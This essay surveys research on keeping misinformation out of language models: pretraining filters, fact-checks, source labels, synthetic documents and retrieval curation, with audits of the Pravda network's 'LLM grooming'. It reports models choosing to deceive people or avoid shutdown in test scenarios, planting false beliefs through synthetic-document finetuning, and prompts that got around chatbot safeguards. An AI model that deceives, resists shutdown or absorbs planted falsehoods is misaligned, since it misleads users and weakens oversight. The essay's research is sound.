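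On a multiple-choice test of related knowledge, filtering reduced accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering cut the model's advantage over guessing by a third, from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points. Tests of general knowledge, prose and code showed no significant loss.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) got a larger effect in models with 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model extract technical terms from 24,453 documents on biology with possible military uses. About 92% of the documents in the pretraining corpus contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks. The strictest filter deleted the rest. A less strict version used a classifier to keep some harmless documents in the last phase of training.

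The filtered models did no better than chance on questions where they had to assess each possible answer separately. Their general scores didn't noticeably fall, even though the strict filter had removed over 8% of the corpus. They also resisted relearning the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times what models with the best post-training safeguards could withstand.

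### Removing knowledge and removing a false belief

Filtering is unlikely to work as well on misinformation. A weapons filter mostly has to recognise a subject, and technical vocabulary is a good clue to the subject. O'Brien and colleagues could delete harmless biology papers without doing much damage. But true and false pages about vaccines use the same words, and a filter that deleted both would remove the corrections along with the errors.

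Filtering out misinformation also has a different aim from filtering out dangerous knowledge. A model is safer if it can only guess at questions about dangerous viruses, but one that can only guess whether vaccines cause autism is still a bad source of medical advice. A misinformation filter therefore has to leave enough good text for the model to give the right answer and identify the wrong one.

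O'Brien and colleagues suggest another reason why filtering works better for some things than for others. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of it. A propensity, such as a tendency to write toxic text, doesn't depend on precise knowledge and can survive heavy filtering. They offer this hypothesis to explain why filtering out toxic text worked less well in other studies.

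Some misinformation seems easier to filter out than the rest. The claim that police arrested 183 arsonists is specific and appeared in a limited number of posts, so filtering might remove it. A general readiness to blame disasters on a hidden enemy is probably harder to remove, because it could come from novels, films and thousands of unrelated stories. Common superstitions are also hard to remove because they appear in so much ordinary writing.

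O'Brien and colleagues also had Claude rewrite the biology documents with errors in them, and added these to the training data in the hope of making the models even less capable. This did little to suppress the knowledge, and further training on the false documents often improved the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that the models learned enough biology from the documents to guess better, while the errors were too scattered to create a coherent false belief. In the experiments on capital cities, by contrast, hundreds of documents repeated the same error. If this explanation is right, a misinformation filter should prioritize false claims that many pages repeat over isolated mistakes.

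Filtering also does not stop a model from using false text it is given after training. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it successfully.

### Whether a model needs to see falsehoods

Some researchers argue that a model has to see bad text to recognise it. Li, Chen and colleagues tested this for toxicity in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). They trained models with about one billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text and varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive content. The 4chan posts made up as much as 25% of the corpus. Models trained on a larger share of them were better at detecting toxic text.

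The models also wrote more toxic text, but their toxicity was easier to reduce. Li and colleagues used steering, which finds the internal activity associated with toxicity and shifts it in the opposite direction while the model writes. On one test, where a higher score means more toxic text, weak steering reduced the score of a model trained on clean text from 41.4 to 36.3. For a model trained with 10% 4chan posts, the score fell from 49.5 to 16.3. Beyond 10%, the benefit shrank. A common form of post-training on people's preferences also worked better after some exposure to 4chan, but training on example answers improved very little. Longpre and colleagues found that toxicity filters make models worse at recognising toxicity, which is consistent with these results.

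I don't think this result carries over easily to misinformation. A model can learn what insults look like by reading them, because an insult is usually recognisable from its words, but a false report of 183 arrests looks just like a true one.

To recognise such a report as false, a model needs training text that presents it together with the reason it is wrong. Fact-checks, refutations and histories of medicine do this. The argument from toxicity is therefore a good reason to keep pages that quote false claims to reject them, but a much weaker reason to keep the original misinformation. The originals might still help a model recognise a myth in unfamiliar wording, since a refutation usually quotes only one or two versions. Researchers could test this by repeating Li and colleagues' experiment with misinformation in place of 4chan data. Steering would suit this test because its inventors first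 proposed it as a way to reduce false statements.

### The missing large-scale test

No one seems to have published an experiment that filtered misinformation from a large pretraining corpus and compared the resulting model with an unfiltered one. Bergmanis and colleagues built a filter but did not make this comparison. The two weapons studies compared filtered and unfiltered models, but their filters removed weapons-related text rather than misinformation.

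The nearest direct evidence is Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment. Replacing the false posts with neutral text, which is equivalent to using a perfect filter, nearly eliminated the claim about arson arrests. But the researchers knew exactly which 100 passages to replace. A real filter would miss some false posts and delete some of the corrections, and the model might still learn the story from other pages.

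A proper test would need at least three models: one trained on the whole corpus, one on the filtered corpus, and one on a corpus with the same number of documents removed at random. The third would show how much of any change came from having less varied text. Researchers would ask all three about the targeted falsehoods and about true facts on the same subjects, before and after post-training. O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at a nonprofit laboratory and a British government institute, have already trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters for this kind of comparison, so researchers outside the largest AI companies could run a useful first test.

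## Adding corrections and source labels to training data

A filter has trouble telling a false page from a refutation that uses the same words. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping the false text and adding information that helps the model judge it, such as a fact-check of the claim or a label showing where each page came from. They can also have new documents written that repeatedly state the truth.

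### Fact-checks as training text

Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, and other researchers found that fact-checks in training data may greatly improve models' answers about foreign propaganda, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*.

The preprint *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* tested four leading models on 63 fabricated stories from eight documented influence operations. It collected 2,268 answers, an average of nine per story from each model. The models rejected the fabrication in 81% of answers and repeated it in 3%. The remaining 16% would have left a reader unable to tell whether the story was true.

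Models rejected 93% of the stories that at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, and 76% of the others. The overall rate was 81%, which implies that only about three in ten of the stories had been debunked. The 93% is therefore based on roughly 19 stories, even if the models gave many answers about each. Because the models seldom repeated any of the stories, most of the 17-point gap must come from fewer noncommittal answers rather than fewer falsehoods.

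The fact-checks may also have had a smaller effect than the gap suggests. Fact-checkers tend to pick stories that have spread widely, and newspapers and officials often deny those too. Fact-checkers probably also pick some forgeries because they are easy to expose, which would make them easier for a model to reject as well.

A chatbot with web access could also have looked the fact-check up. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, questioned chatbots just before and after publishing its articles, and some wrong answers became right within days, far too soon for the articles to have entered training. The preprint's evidence for training is that models repeated the specific vocabulary of published corrections when those corrections were available during their training windows. This evidence is reasonable, but the researchers call the analysis exploratory, and a newspaper that quoted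 a fact-check would have put the same words into the training data.

Older evidence gives the idea less support. In *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged claims that PolitiFact had rated. The researchers saw no sudden drop in accuracy for claims from after the models' training ended, though a drop would be expected if the models had been recalling PolitiFact's verdicts. But politicians repeat claims, so older coverage may have given the models enough information to judge many of the newer ones.

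One fact-check is unlikely to outweigh a much-copied falsehood. When Tian and Rizoiu mixed true and false statements about capital cities in training data, models favored the false ones once they clearly outnumbered the true ones. A real fact-check may work better than a bare statement of the right capital because it names the false claim and rejects it. Post-training may also have taught commercial models to favor fact-checkers' conclusions. The order of training could matter too, since training on corrections after the falsehoods restored the right capitals in Tian and Rizoiu's direct test but not in their decision game.

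### The same claim from two sources

Fact-checkers reach only a small share of false claims. A source label could help with the rest, because a model can use the source's record to estimate whether a new claim is true.

Suppose two sources both state that bixonimania is a recognised eye disease, and that without either statement the claim has a one in ten chance of being true. On yes-or-no claims, source A has been right nine times out of ten and source B only half the time. The odds before reading are 1 to 9. Bayes' rule multiplies them by the source's odds of being right:

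- source A: 1/9 × 9/1 = 1, or a 50% chance that the claim is true
- source B: 1/9 × 1/1 = 1/9, which leaves the chance at 10%

So the same sentence should move a careful reader a long way when it comes from A and not at all when it comes from B. (The calculation assumes that each source errs equally often on true and false claims.)

Language models have no such rule built in. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether ordinary training produces something like it. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings and trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on two kinds of document. Definitions paired a string with a person, for example "xyz" with Cleopatra. Separate questions and answers gave facts about the person, for example that xyz was a queen. Each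 definition began with one of two tags, also random strings. One tag appeared only on definitions that fitted the answers, and the other only on definitions that didn't.

In the second stage the model saw only new definitions, some with each tag, and no answers to check them against. When it was then asked about the newly defined people, it did better on those whose definitions had carried the reliable tag, so it had learned more from the source with the better record. The effect was small but held up over 20 repetitions, and it grew with model size, becoming noticeable at about one billion parameters.

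All the new definitions were correct, including those under the unreliable tag. The model had learned to take less from an unreliable source even when its information was correct. This is sensible on average, but it would put a neglected minority view at a disadvantage even if that view were true.

The model also trusted the reliable source too much. When the researchers made each tag 95% consistent instead of perfectly consistent, the model absorbed the reliable source's occasional false definitions more than the unreliable source's occasional true ones, even though the answers in its training data contradicted the false definitions. A model that had learned to trust leading medical journals might likewise have been more inclined to believe Andrew Wakefield's paper.

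When the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind a string, it did better with a third tag it had not seen before than with the reliable one. They couldn't explain this result, which leaves it unclear how much the model had learned to rely on the good source and how much it had only learned to discount the bad one.

The model also does not seem to retain where its information came from. With the standard word order, Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not tell from its internal activity which tag a definition had carried. A model trained on labelled text might therefore give more accurate answers but still be unable to tell a user what sources they are based on. It would then not be weighing evidence as a truth-seeking system should.

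These experiments used toy data, and the random tags had a clear record from which the model could learn. On the web, a model can judge a source only by how well it fits the rest of the corpus. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could gain credibility this way if enough pages appear to support one another.

### Web addresses as labels

The easiest source label to add is the web address, which many corpora already record. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of pretraining. They left it out for the last 10% so the model would also work without it. This last phase is necessary because a model that saw domain names throughout training averaged only 50.3% on ten standard tests without them,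 compared with 55.7% for a model trained the ordinary way.

With both phases, a model of 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% after 160 billion tokens. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score. On TruthfulQA, one of the ten tests, the score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%. This is weak evidence of greater truthfulness, because Gao and colleagues trained each model only once and a gap of that size on 817 questions could easily be chance. Simply training for longer also gave 37.8%.

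The addresses also gave users some control. When a prompt began with the address of factmonster.com, a trivia site, the model scored 60.9% on a test of common sense, compared with 53.6% when it began with 4chan's. Starting with Wikipedia's address made the model's writing less toxic. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also helped. This is convenient for developers who want careful writing, but it means that the model responds to what a name suggests and can't check whether the label is accurate.

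Gao and colleagues got the same average score when they replaced each address with a random string, so the benefit in training also did not depend on knowing which sites are good. Learning which documents belonged together apparently helped. The model may then have learned which groups were useful, or it may just have organised its knowledge better without distinguishing groups by quality. Gao and colleagues regard both explanations as preliminary.

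The closest experiment gives little reason to expect that labelling pages with a verdict, such as a reliability score, would help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared several labels and found that only the full web address sped up training. Scores for educational quality and broad labels for topic and format made no noticeable difference. A model can presumably infer from the text whether a page is educational, so the score adds little. Reliability is harder to infer from the text, so a rating might add more, but neither of these experiments included one.

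Training with labels can also make a model perform worse when the labels are missing. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages, so the researchers could control the hidden properties of each text. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring those properties from a short passage than models trained without them. Most questions to a chatbot are short and unlabeled, so a model trained with source labels may be less able to recognize when a question's wording comes from a conspiracy forum.

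Labeling text by web address has the same weakness as filtering by address, because much of the Chinese state-coordinated text in CulturaX would appear to come from unrelated websites. For old text, such as the 1970 textbook on ulcers, a date may be more useful, and Gao and colleagues cite earlier researchers who trained models on text with timestamps.

### Documents written to instil a belief

Developers can generate corrections themselves instead of relying on those other people publish. In synthetic document training, one language model writes thousands of articles that take a chosen statement for granted, and developers train another model on them as if they were ordinary web pages. In April 2025, Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic reported that this method could insert all but the most implausible beliefs.

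*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a typical training set of 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens. One set reported that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban that they had in fact rejected. Another contained false claims about the approval of a drug for the nerve disease ALS.

A model that repeats such a statement might only be reciting it, so *Believe It or Not* looked for signs of deeper belief. The researchers checked whether a model used the new fact in related problems, such as rough estimates several logical steps away, and whether it kept to the fact when challenged or asked to examine its own answer. They also compared the model's internal activity for the new fact with that for genuine knowledge. Beliefs from synthetic documents often passed these tests, while putting the fact in the prompt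 or directly editing the model's internal numbers worked less well. Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were brittle, and their internal activity differed from that of genuine knowledge.

This is encouraging for teaching models true claims, since a true statement should fit what a model has already learned at least as well as a plausible false one. But the evidence comes largely from teaching models falsehoods, and the method does not favour true claims over false ones. It most easily instils believable claims on subjects the model has learned little about, and a competent propagandist could use it to spread false claims of that kind.

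Training on the documents instilled the beliefs even when the original model could recognise the documents as artificial. When asked to judge them, the original model rated the documents on most subjects as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents with an explicit warning at the top. After training, the models rated the documents on their own subject as more realistic than the original model had, so training had also changed how they judged the evidence for their new beliefs. Synthetic documents can be accurate, and a model that learned nothing from them would miss a growing share of accurate text.

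Forty thousand documents is about 1% of what the Pravda network published in 2024, though the network spreads its output over many stories. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces that training left inside a model, and also affected how far the model accepted the false fact. Training on many of these documents without unrelated text leaves traces strong enough for someone with the model from before and after training to work out what the documents were about, but outsiders rarely have both versions of a commercial model.

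### Adding compared with removing

An experiment from December 2025 compared adding documents to training data with removing them, though it concerned how AI systems behave, not facts about the world. The researchers tested whether models learn bad conduct from stories and essays about dangerous AI. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and gave them scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding being shut down. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, a keyword filter removed most discussion of AI by dropping about 9% of the pretraining documents. A third learned from filtered text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems faced similar choices and behaved well. The synthetic documents made up only 1% of the text in a late phase of training.

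After identical post-training, and without special instructions in the prompt, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 46% of the time, compared with 35% for the model with the added documents. Depending on the prompt, the model with the added documents scored 6 to 10 percentage points better than the model with filtering alone, so more than half of the improvement came from the additions.

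The researchers generated the added examples from many of the same scenarios they used in the test, with an average of 123 good examples for each, which gave the additions an advantage. They held back a second set of 1,503 questions to check whether the effect extended beyond those scenarios. The experiment can't show whether adding good examples would have been enough by itself, because it had no clean comparison in which a model received them but no filtering was done.

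The effect of the added documents seems to have lasted when the researchers trained the finished models further on harmless material, mainly multiple-choice questions and programming exercises. The model trained on ordinary text returned to the rate of misaligned choices it had shown before post-training, while the filtered model and the one with added documents improved. If the same is true of misconceptions, a falsehood that post-training has suppressed could return when someone adapts the model for another purpose.

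The same ranking may not hold for public facts. The comparison measured how an AI system behaves, which is a general tendency. If O'Brien and colleagues are right that filters work worst on general tendencies, it tested filtering where it is weakest, and removal might do better on a specific claim such as the 183 arrests for arson. Good examples of conduct may also carry over to new situations, whereas a fact-check of the bushfire story teaches a model nothing about vaccines. A developer who relies on adding corrections therefore needs an accurate, up-to-date one for each falsehood.

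## Curating what a chatbot retrieves

A chatbot that searches the web can use a new fact-check within days, as Full Fact saw with its own articles, whereas adding the fact-check to a training corpus can help only models trained later.

### From a question to a cited answer

Chatbots differ in the details, but an answer based on web search usually takes five steps:

1. The model decides whether to search and writes one or more queries.
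2. A search engine finds matching pages and ranks them.
3. Software selects some of these pages, or passages from them, and puts them in the model's prompt.
4. The model writes an answer, using the passages and what it learned in training.
5. The model or the software around it attaches citations.

A chatbot's citations are an imperfect record of what its answer relied on. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which chatbots often fetched many pages but cited few, or answered without fetching any.

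A curator mostly acts at the second and third steps. They can block some sites, move credible pages up the ranking, or replace the open web with a vetted database. They can also warn the user when a search finds little reliable coverage.

### A vetted database of fact-checks

The database produced the most impressive results. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and 2024. The models had to predict PolitiFact's rating, one of six labels from "True" to "Pants on Fire" (false and ridiculous), or answer "Not enough information".

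GPT-3.5 summarised 24,451 PolitiFact articles for the database. Software converted the claim and each summary into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then gave the model the three, six or nine summaries closest to the claim.

The researchers scored the models by macro F1. For each label, precision is the share of the model's uses of the label that match PolitiFact's, and recall is the share of PolitiFact's uses that the model reproduces. F1 combines them:

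F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the six labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. GPT-4o with web search and the database was always right when it labelled a claim "Pants on Fire" (precision 1.00), but it found only 64% of such claims (recall 0.64). Its F1 for that label was 2 × 1.00 × 0.64 / 1.64 = 0.78. The other five labels scored between 0.91 and 0.97, which made the macro F1 0.92.

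These are some of the results, with six summaries for each claim where the model used the database:

| Model | Alone | Web search | Database | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | not tested | 0.38 | not tested |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, scored only about 0.06 higher on average than comparable standard models. Web search helped OpenAI's models a lot but did not help Google's. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, so its searches probably found little of use.

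The database raised macro F1 by 233% on average, a figure that is large partly because the starting scores were low. GPT-4o with web search gained only 21% from the database but reached the highest score, while the smallest Llama model gained 173% and still did badly. GPT-4o mini did worse with both sources than with the database alone, which may mean that ordinary web results interfered with its use of the vetted ones. However, its search version is a separate model and could differ in other ways.

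The models had to reproduce one organisation's exact rating, and Chloe Lim's comparison showed that other professional fact-checkers often choose a different one. The low starting scores therefore don't show that the models couldn't tell true claims from false ones. In an earlier study that DeVerna and colleagues cite, GPT-3 was right nearly 70% of the time when it had to choose between true and false.

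A bigger problem is that the database usually contained the answer. Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and for 98% of claims, the six summaries supplied to the model included the one for PolitiFact's article on that same claim. A model could score well by finding that summary and copying the verdict. The test therefore shows that models can use an existing judgement, which is valuable because politicians repeat themselves and old hoaxes come back. It provides little evidence about whether good sources help a model judge a new claim.

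Researchers could test that by removing the verdicts from the summaries, or by removing the matching article and leaving only related ones. The results might resemble what happened with the few claims for which the search missed the matching summary. The models often chose a rating for those claims, even though they had been told to answer "Not enough information" if the summaries weren't relevant. A developer who relies on a vetted database therefore needs some other way to notice when it doesn't cover a question.

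### Blocking sources, and the dispute over the Pravda network

Blocking takes less work than building a database, but chatbots don't reliably block even sites that governments have banned. The EU blocked the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) describes an investigation in which Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots still gave users access to content from sanctioned Russian outlets.

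Researchers disagree about how propaganda gets into chatbots' answers, and the argument has centred on the Pravda network, the group of pro-Russian websites that Tilde blocked from its training data. In March 2025, NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* reported that ten chatbots had repeated false claims from the network in about a third of their answers. NewsGuard attributed this to deliberate infiltration and used the term "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with text so that language models will repeat it.

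NewsGuard has reasonably good evidence that the network is meant to influence chatbots, but this doesn't show that it has succeeded. The network publishes millions of articles a year, yet one of its main English-language sites had only about 955 visitors a month. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, told a meeting there that spreading Russian narratives could "actually change worldwide AI".

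In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure from their own April 2025 test. They attribute the false answers they found mainly to data voids (subjects with little reliable coverage).

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 45, about 15 false claims | 13 |
| Repeats | none | 4 in each of 2 countries |
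| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers repeating or supporting a false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Answers linking to the network | 12% | 8% |

A third of NewsGuard's prompts were written as if by a "malign actor" trying to produce misinformation, and some included instructions for getting around a chatbot's safeguards. These prompts probably raised the number of false answers, but ordinary questions also produced them. Four of the ten chatbots wrongly said yes when asked simply whether Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Donald Trump.

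Alyukov and colleagues adapted five of their 13 prompts from NewsGuard's report, which allows a rough comparison. Those five prompts produced 160 answers. In the whole study, 21 answers supported a false claim, so even if all 21 came from these five prompts, their rate would be 13%. The choice of claims therefore can't explain the entire gap between the two studies.

The two teams also counted misinformation differently. NewsGuard's analysts included answers that repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed it. About ten of the answers Alyukov and colleagues collected cited the network as one side of "conflicting reports". Counting these as false would raise their rate from 5% to only about 7%, though this would miss any hedged answers that didn't cite the network. The choice of chatbots probably matters too, since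 Gemini produced 14 of the 21 false answers and Microsoft's Copilot produced almost all the links to the network.

All 34 answers that cited the network came from NewsGuard's prompts or from prompts about obscure details, such as particular biological laboratories. None came from the three prompts about famous falsehoods that major newspapers had debunked. This pattern suggests data voids, but 416 answers to 13 prompts are much weaker evidence than answers to 416 different prompts would be.

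A propagandist can use an existing data void or create one. Sadeghi (2025) of NewsGuard gives an example in *AI and Data Voids*. Russian state media claimed that a missile strike in Ukraine had killed Jepp Hansen, supposedly a Danish pilot and instructor. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor. No reliable outlet had written about Hansen because he didn't exist, and several chatbots reported his death as fact. The bixonimania hoax worked in much the same way. Sadeghi also found that chatbots do well on events with a lot of coverage, such as the Bucha massacre, so NewsGuard's position is fairly close to that of its critics.

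It is still disputed whether the network has influenced models through training and how much its pages add to other sources of the same claims. Researchers could test the first by asking the same questions with web search turned off, and the second by removing the network's pages from the search results and counting how many false answers disappear. They could also follow a set of obscure claims over time and see whether answers improve when reliable outlets cover them. None of the audits described here ran these tests, but a few later results help.

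After NewsGuard's first report, some chatbots stopped citing the network, but Sadeghi reports that in May 2025 they still repeated Russian falsehoods, citing other unreliable sites instead. This fits how the network operates, because it republishes material from state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It also constantly adds new domains, so a blocklist is soon out of date. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in arguing that blocking websites is not enough, because it sells AI companies a service that tracks false claims as well as websites, but the argument seems right. The list of known Chinese news sites had the same weakness when Waight and colleagues compared it with the text in CulturaX.

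The largest test so far suggests that chatbots rarely repeat Kremlin propaganda to ordinary users. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the researchers generated the questions from propaganda. The rate was lower for general questions about Ukraine. When models did give the Kremlin's view, they challenged it more than half the time.

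Rates can be higher for a narrower set of claims. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) summarises a study by the British think tank Demos of 3,000 answers from five models about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About 17% of the answers supported or amplified the claims, 52% refuted them, and 31% used them without mentioning their source. The failure rate is therefore 17%, or 48% if the answers that didn't mention the source are counted as failures.

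Whether a chatbot cites outlets that hostile states own or influence seems to depend more on the language of the answer than on the Pravda network. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants around Latvia's 2026 election. The assistants cited such outlets in 34.6% of their Russian answers, 9.8% of their English ones and 4.0% of their Latvian ones. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these citations, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions.

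The assistants search in the user's language, and Russian state media publish a great deal in Russian on major subjects. This probably explains these results better than data voids alone, because the state outlets appeared most often on well-documented topics, and the rate was lowest in Latvian, which has far fewer speakers than Russian. The answers were generally factual, even with state outlets among their sources, but they seldom told readers that the state was behind those outlets. A label would help, and it is easy to add because these outlets don't hide who owns them.

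### What chatbots cite and whether it supports the answer

Outside these contested subjects, most of the sources that chatbots cite are respectable. According to *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of the sources in the PolitiFact experiment as generally credible. The sources leaned left, even with PolitiFact itself excluded. DeVerna and colleagues measured a site's leaning by whether Democrats or Republicans had shared it on Twitter, so the measure reflects the site's audience and not necessarily its content.

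Vykopal and colleagues asked four assistants about 100 claims, most of them false, on health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters. They used site ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check and left out unrated sites. They also split the answers into single claims and had a language model check each against the cited pages.

| Assistant | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Conversations citing a disinformation site | Claims the cited pages support |
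|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% | 84.5% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% | 74.1% |

A small share of bad sources can affect many conversations. Only 2% of GPT-5's sources were non-credible, but it cited about 20 sources per conversation, compared with about six for Perplexity, and roughly one GPT-5 conversation in seven included a disinformation site. GPT-5 usually didn't rely on such sites, since non-credible sources supported only 1.4% of its claims. Qwen Chat rarely cited bad sources, but when it did, they supported around 60% of the claims in the answer.

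*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) is the biggest study of citation support and covers the AI summaries that appear above Google's search results. The researchers, at Washington University in St. Louis, ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days and got 7,583 overviews. On the merged expert ratings of Lin, Lasser and colleagues, the cited sites averaged 0.73 out of 1, compared with 0.65 for the ordinary results on the same page. Nearly 30% of the cited sites weren't elsewhere on that page, and these scored slightly higher than the rest. Google therefore seems to choose sources for its overviews by different criteria from those it uses to rank ordinary results.

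Xu and colleagues then split the overviews into 98,020 claims and used a language model to check them. The cited pages failed to support 11.0%:

- no cited page that the researchers could read mentioned the claim: 7.0%
- a cited page contradicted it: 2.7%
- cited pages disagreed with one another: 1.4%

One overview said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but its source explained that the spacecraft would only loop around it.

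The 11.0% is probably too high. The researchers didn't read social media pages, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the figure would drop to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts and school closures also changed between the overview and the check. Health had one of the best results, with 94.8% of claims supported.

Oumi, an AI company, got a much worse result, with support for only 67% of claims. It used a set of test questions from OpenAI that Google says contains errors, according to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that accuracy improved when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

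That last figure is more consistent with the Washington University study than it looks, because a low error rate per claim can still leave most answers with at least one error. Overviews in that study contained about 13 claims each, and 58% of them had at least one claim that the cited pages didn't support. Both results are for complete summaries, so they aren't directly comparable with an older test of news citations by Columbia University's Tow Center. *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time* (Nolan, 2025) reports that AI search tools failed that test over 60% of the time.

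Xu and colleagues found almost no relationship between the quality of a summary's sources and its faithfulness to them (a correlation of about 0.045, where 1 would be a perfect match), and concluded that better sourcing alone is unlikely to reduce unsupported claims. Better sources could still make answers truer, because a source can support a false claim. A faithful summary of a page on bixonimania, for example, would have scored perfectly in this test. Oumi's figures are weak evidence that source quality matters for truth, since the overviews cited Facebook in 7% of inaccurate answers and 5% of accurate ones.

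### Credibility and relevance

The search engine may already have removed most of the bad pages, so the high average quality of cited sources doesn't show that the models themselves judge credibility. To test whether they do, researchers have to give a model conflicting pages and change one feature at a time.

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), by Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein, collected real web pages that gave opposite answers to controversial questions and recorded which answers models adopted. The models relied heavily on how closely a page matched the question. They largely ignored features people tend to look for, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. Someone who wanted to mislead such a model would therefore do best to write a page that answers the exact question, as Thomas Germain did with his hot dog ranking.

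Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better. When GPT-5 used its slower "thinking" mode, 85.8% of its sources were credible, compared with 69.8% otherwise. But GPT-5 switched to this mode automatically, in about a tenth of the conversations, so the questions in those conversations may have differed from the rest. The user's wording had a smaller effect. GPT-4o's share of non-credible sources was 2.7% when the user seemed to believe the false claim and 1.8% when the user wanted to check it, a difference that could be due to chance.

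In *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that AI Overviews cite AI-written pages more often than human-written ones, even after allowing for search rank. AI-written pages can be accurate, but this pattern is hard to explain as a preference for credible sources.

If models can't weigh credibility well, the software can do it for them. Suppose a search engine multiplies a page's relevance by its credibility, both between 0 and 1. These scores are invented:

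| Question | Page | Relevance | Credibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bushfire arrests | False post | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Bushfire arrests | Police statement | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Best hot dog eater in tech journalism | Germain's page | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| Best hot dog eater in tech journalism | Newspaper article on tech journalism | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

Weighting ranks the police statement well above the false post. But Germain's page still ranks first, because no credible page answers the question and weighting can only reorder existing pages.

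Credibility scores can also affect the model more directly. In *CrAM* (2024), Boyi Deng and colleagues reduced the attention that a model pays to documents with low scores, which improved its answers by more than 20% when some of the documents contained misinformation. The method needs good scores, which don't exist for much of the web. In the Washington University study, the merged ratings covered only 60.5% of the pages that AI Overviews cited. A curator has to choose a default score for the rest, and a default low enough to keep out Germain's page would also bury a good local newspaper that nobody has rated.

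### Warning users when coverage is thin

For questions in a data void, the best answer is often that there isn't enough reliable information. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines should detect these queries and warn the chatbot. Search engines already show people some warnings of this kind, though inconsistently. Google also withholds AI Overviews from some searches, but it doesn't publish its rules for doing so. The overviews appeared for 7.5% of searches about politics, compared with 13.7% of searches overall.

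The model alone probably can't be trusted to give the warning, because the models in the PolitiFact experiment so often chose a rating even without the relevant article. It would be more dependable to have the software count the credible, independent sources that address the question and tell the model to express doubt if there are too few. The sources have to be independent because 150 Pravda sites with the same story are one source. The sequence matching that Waight and colleagues used on CulturaX could find many of the copies.

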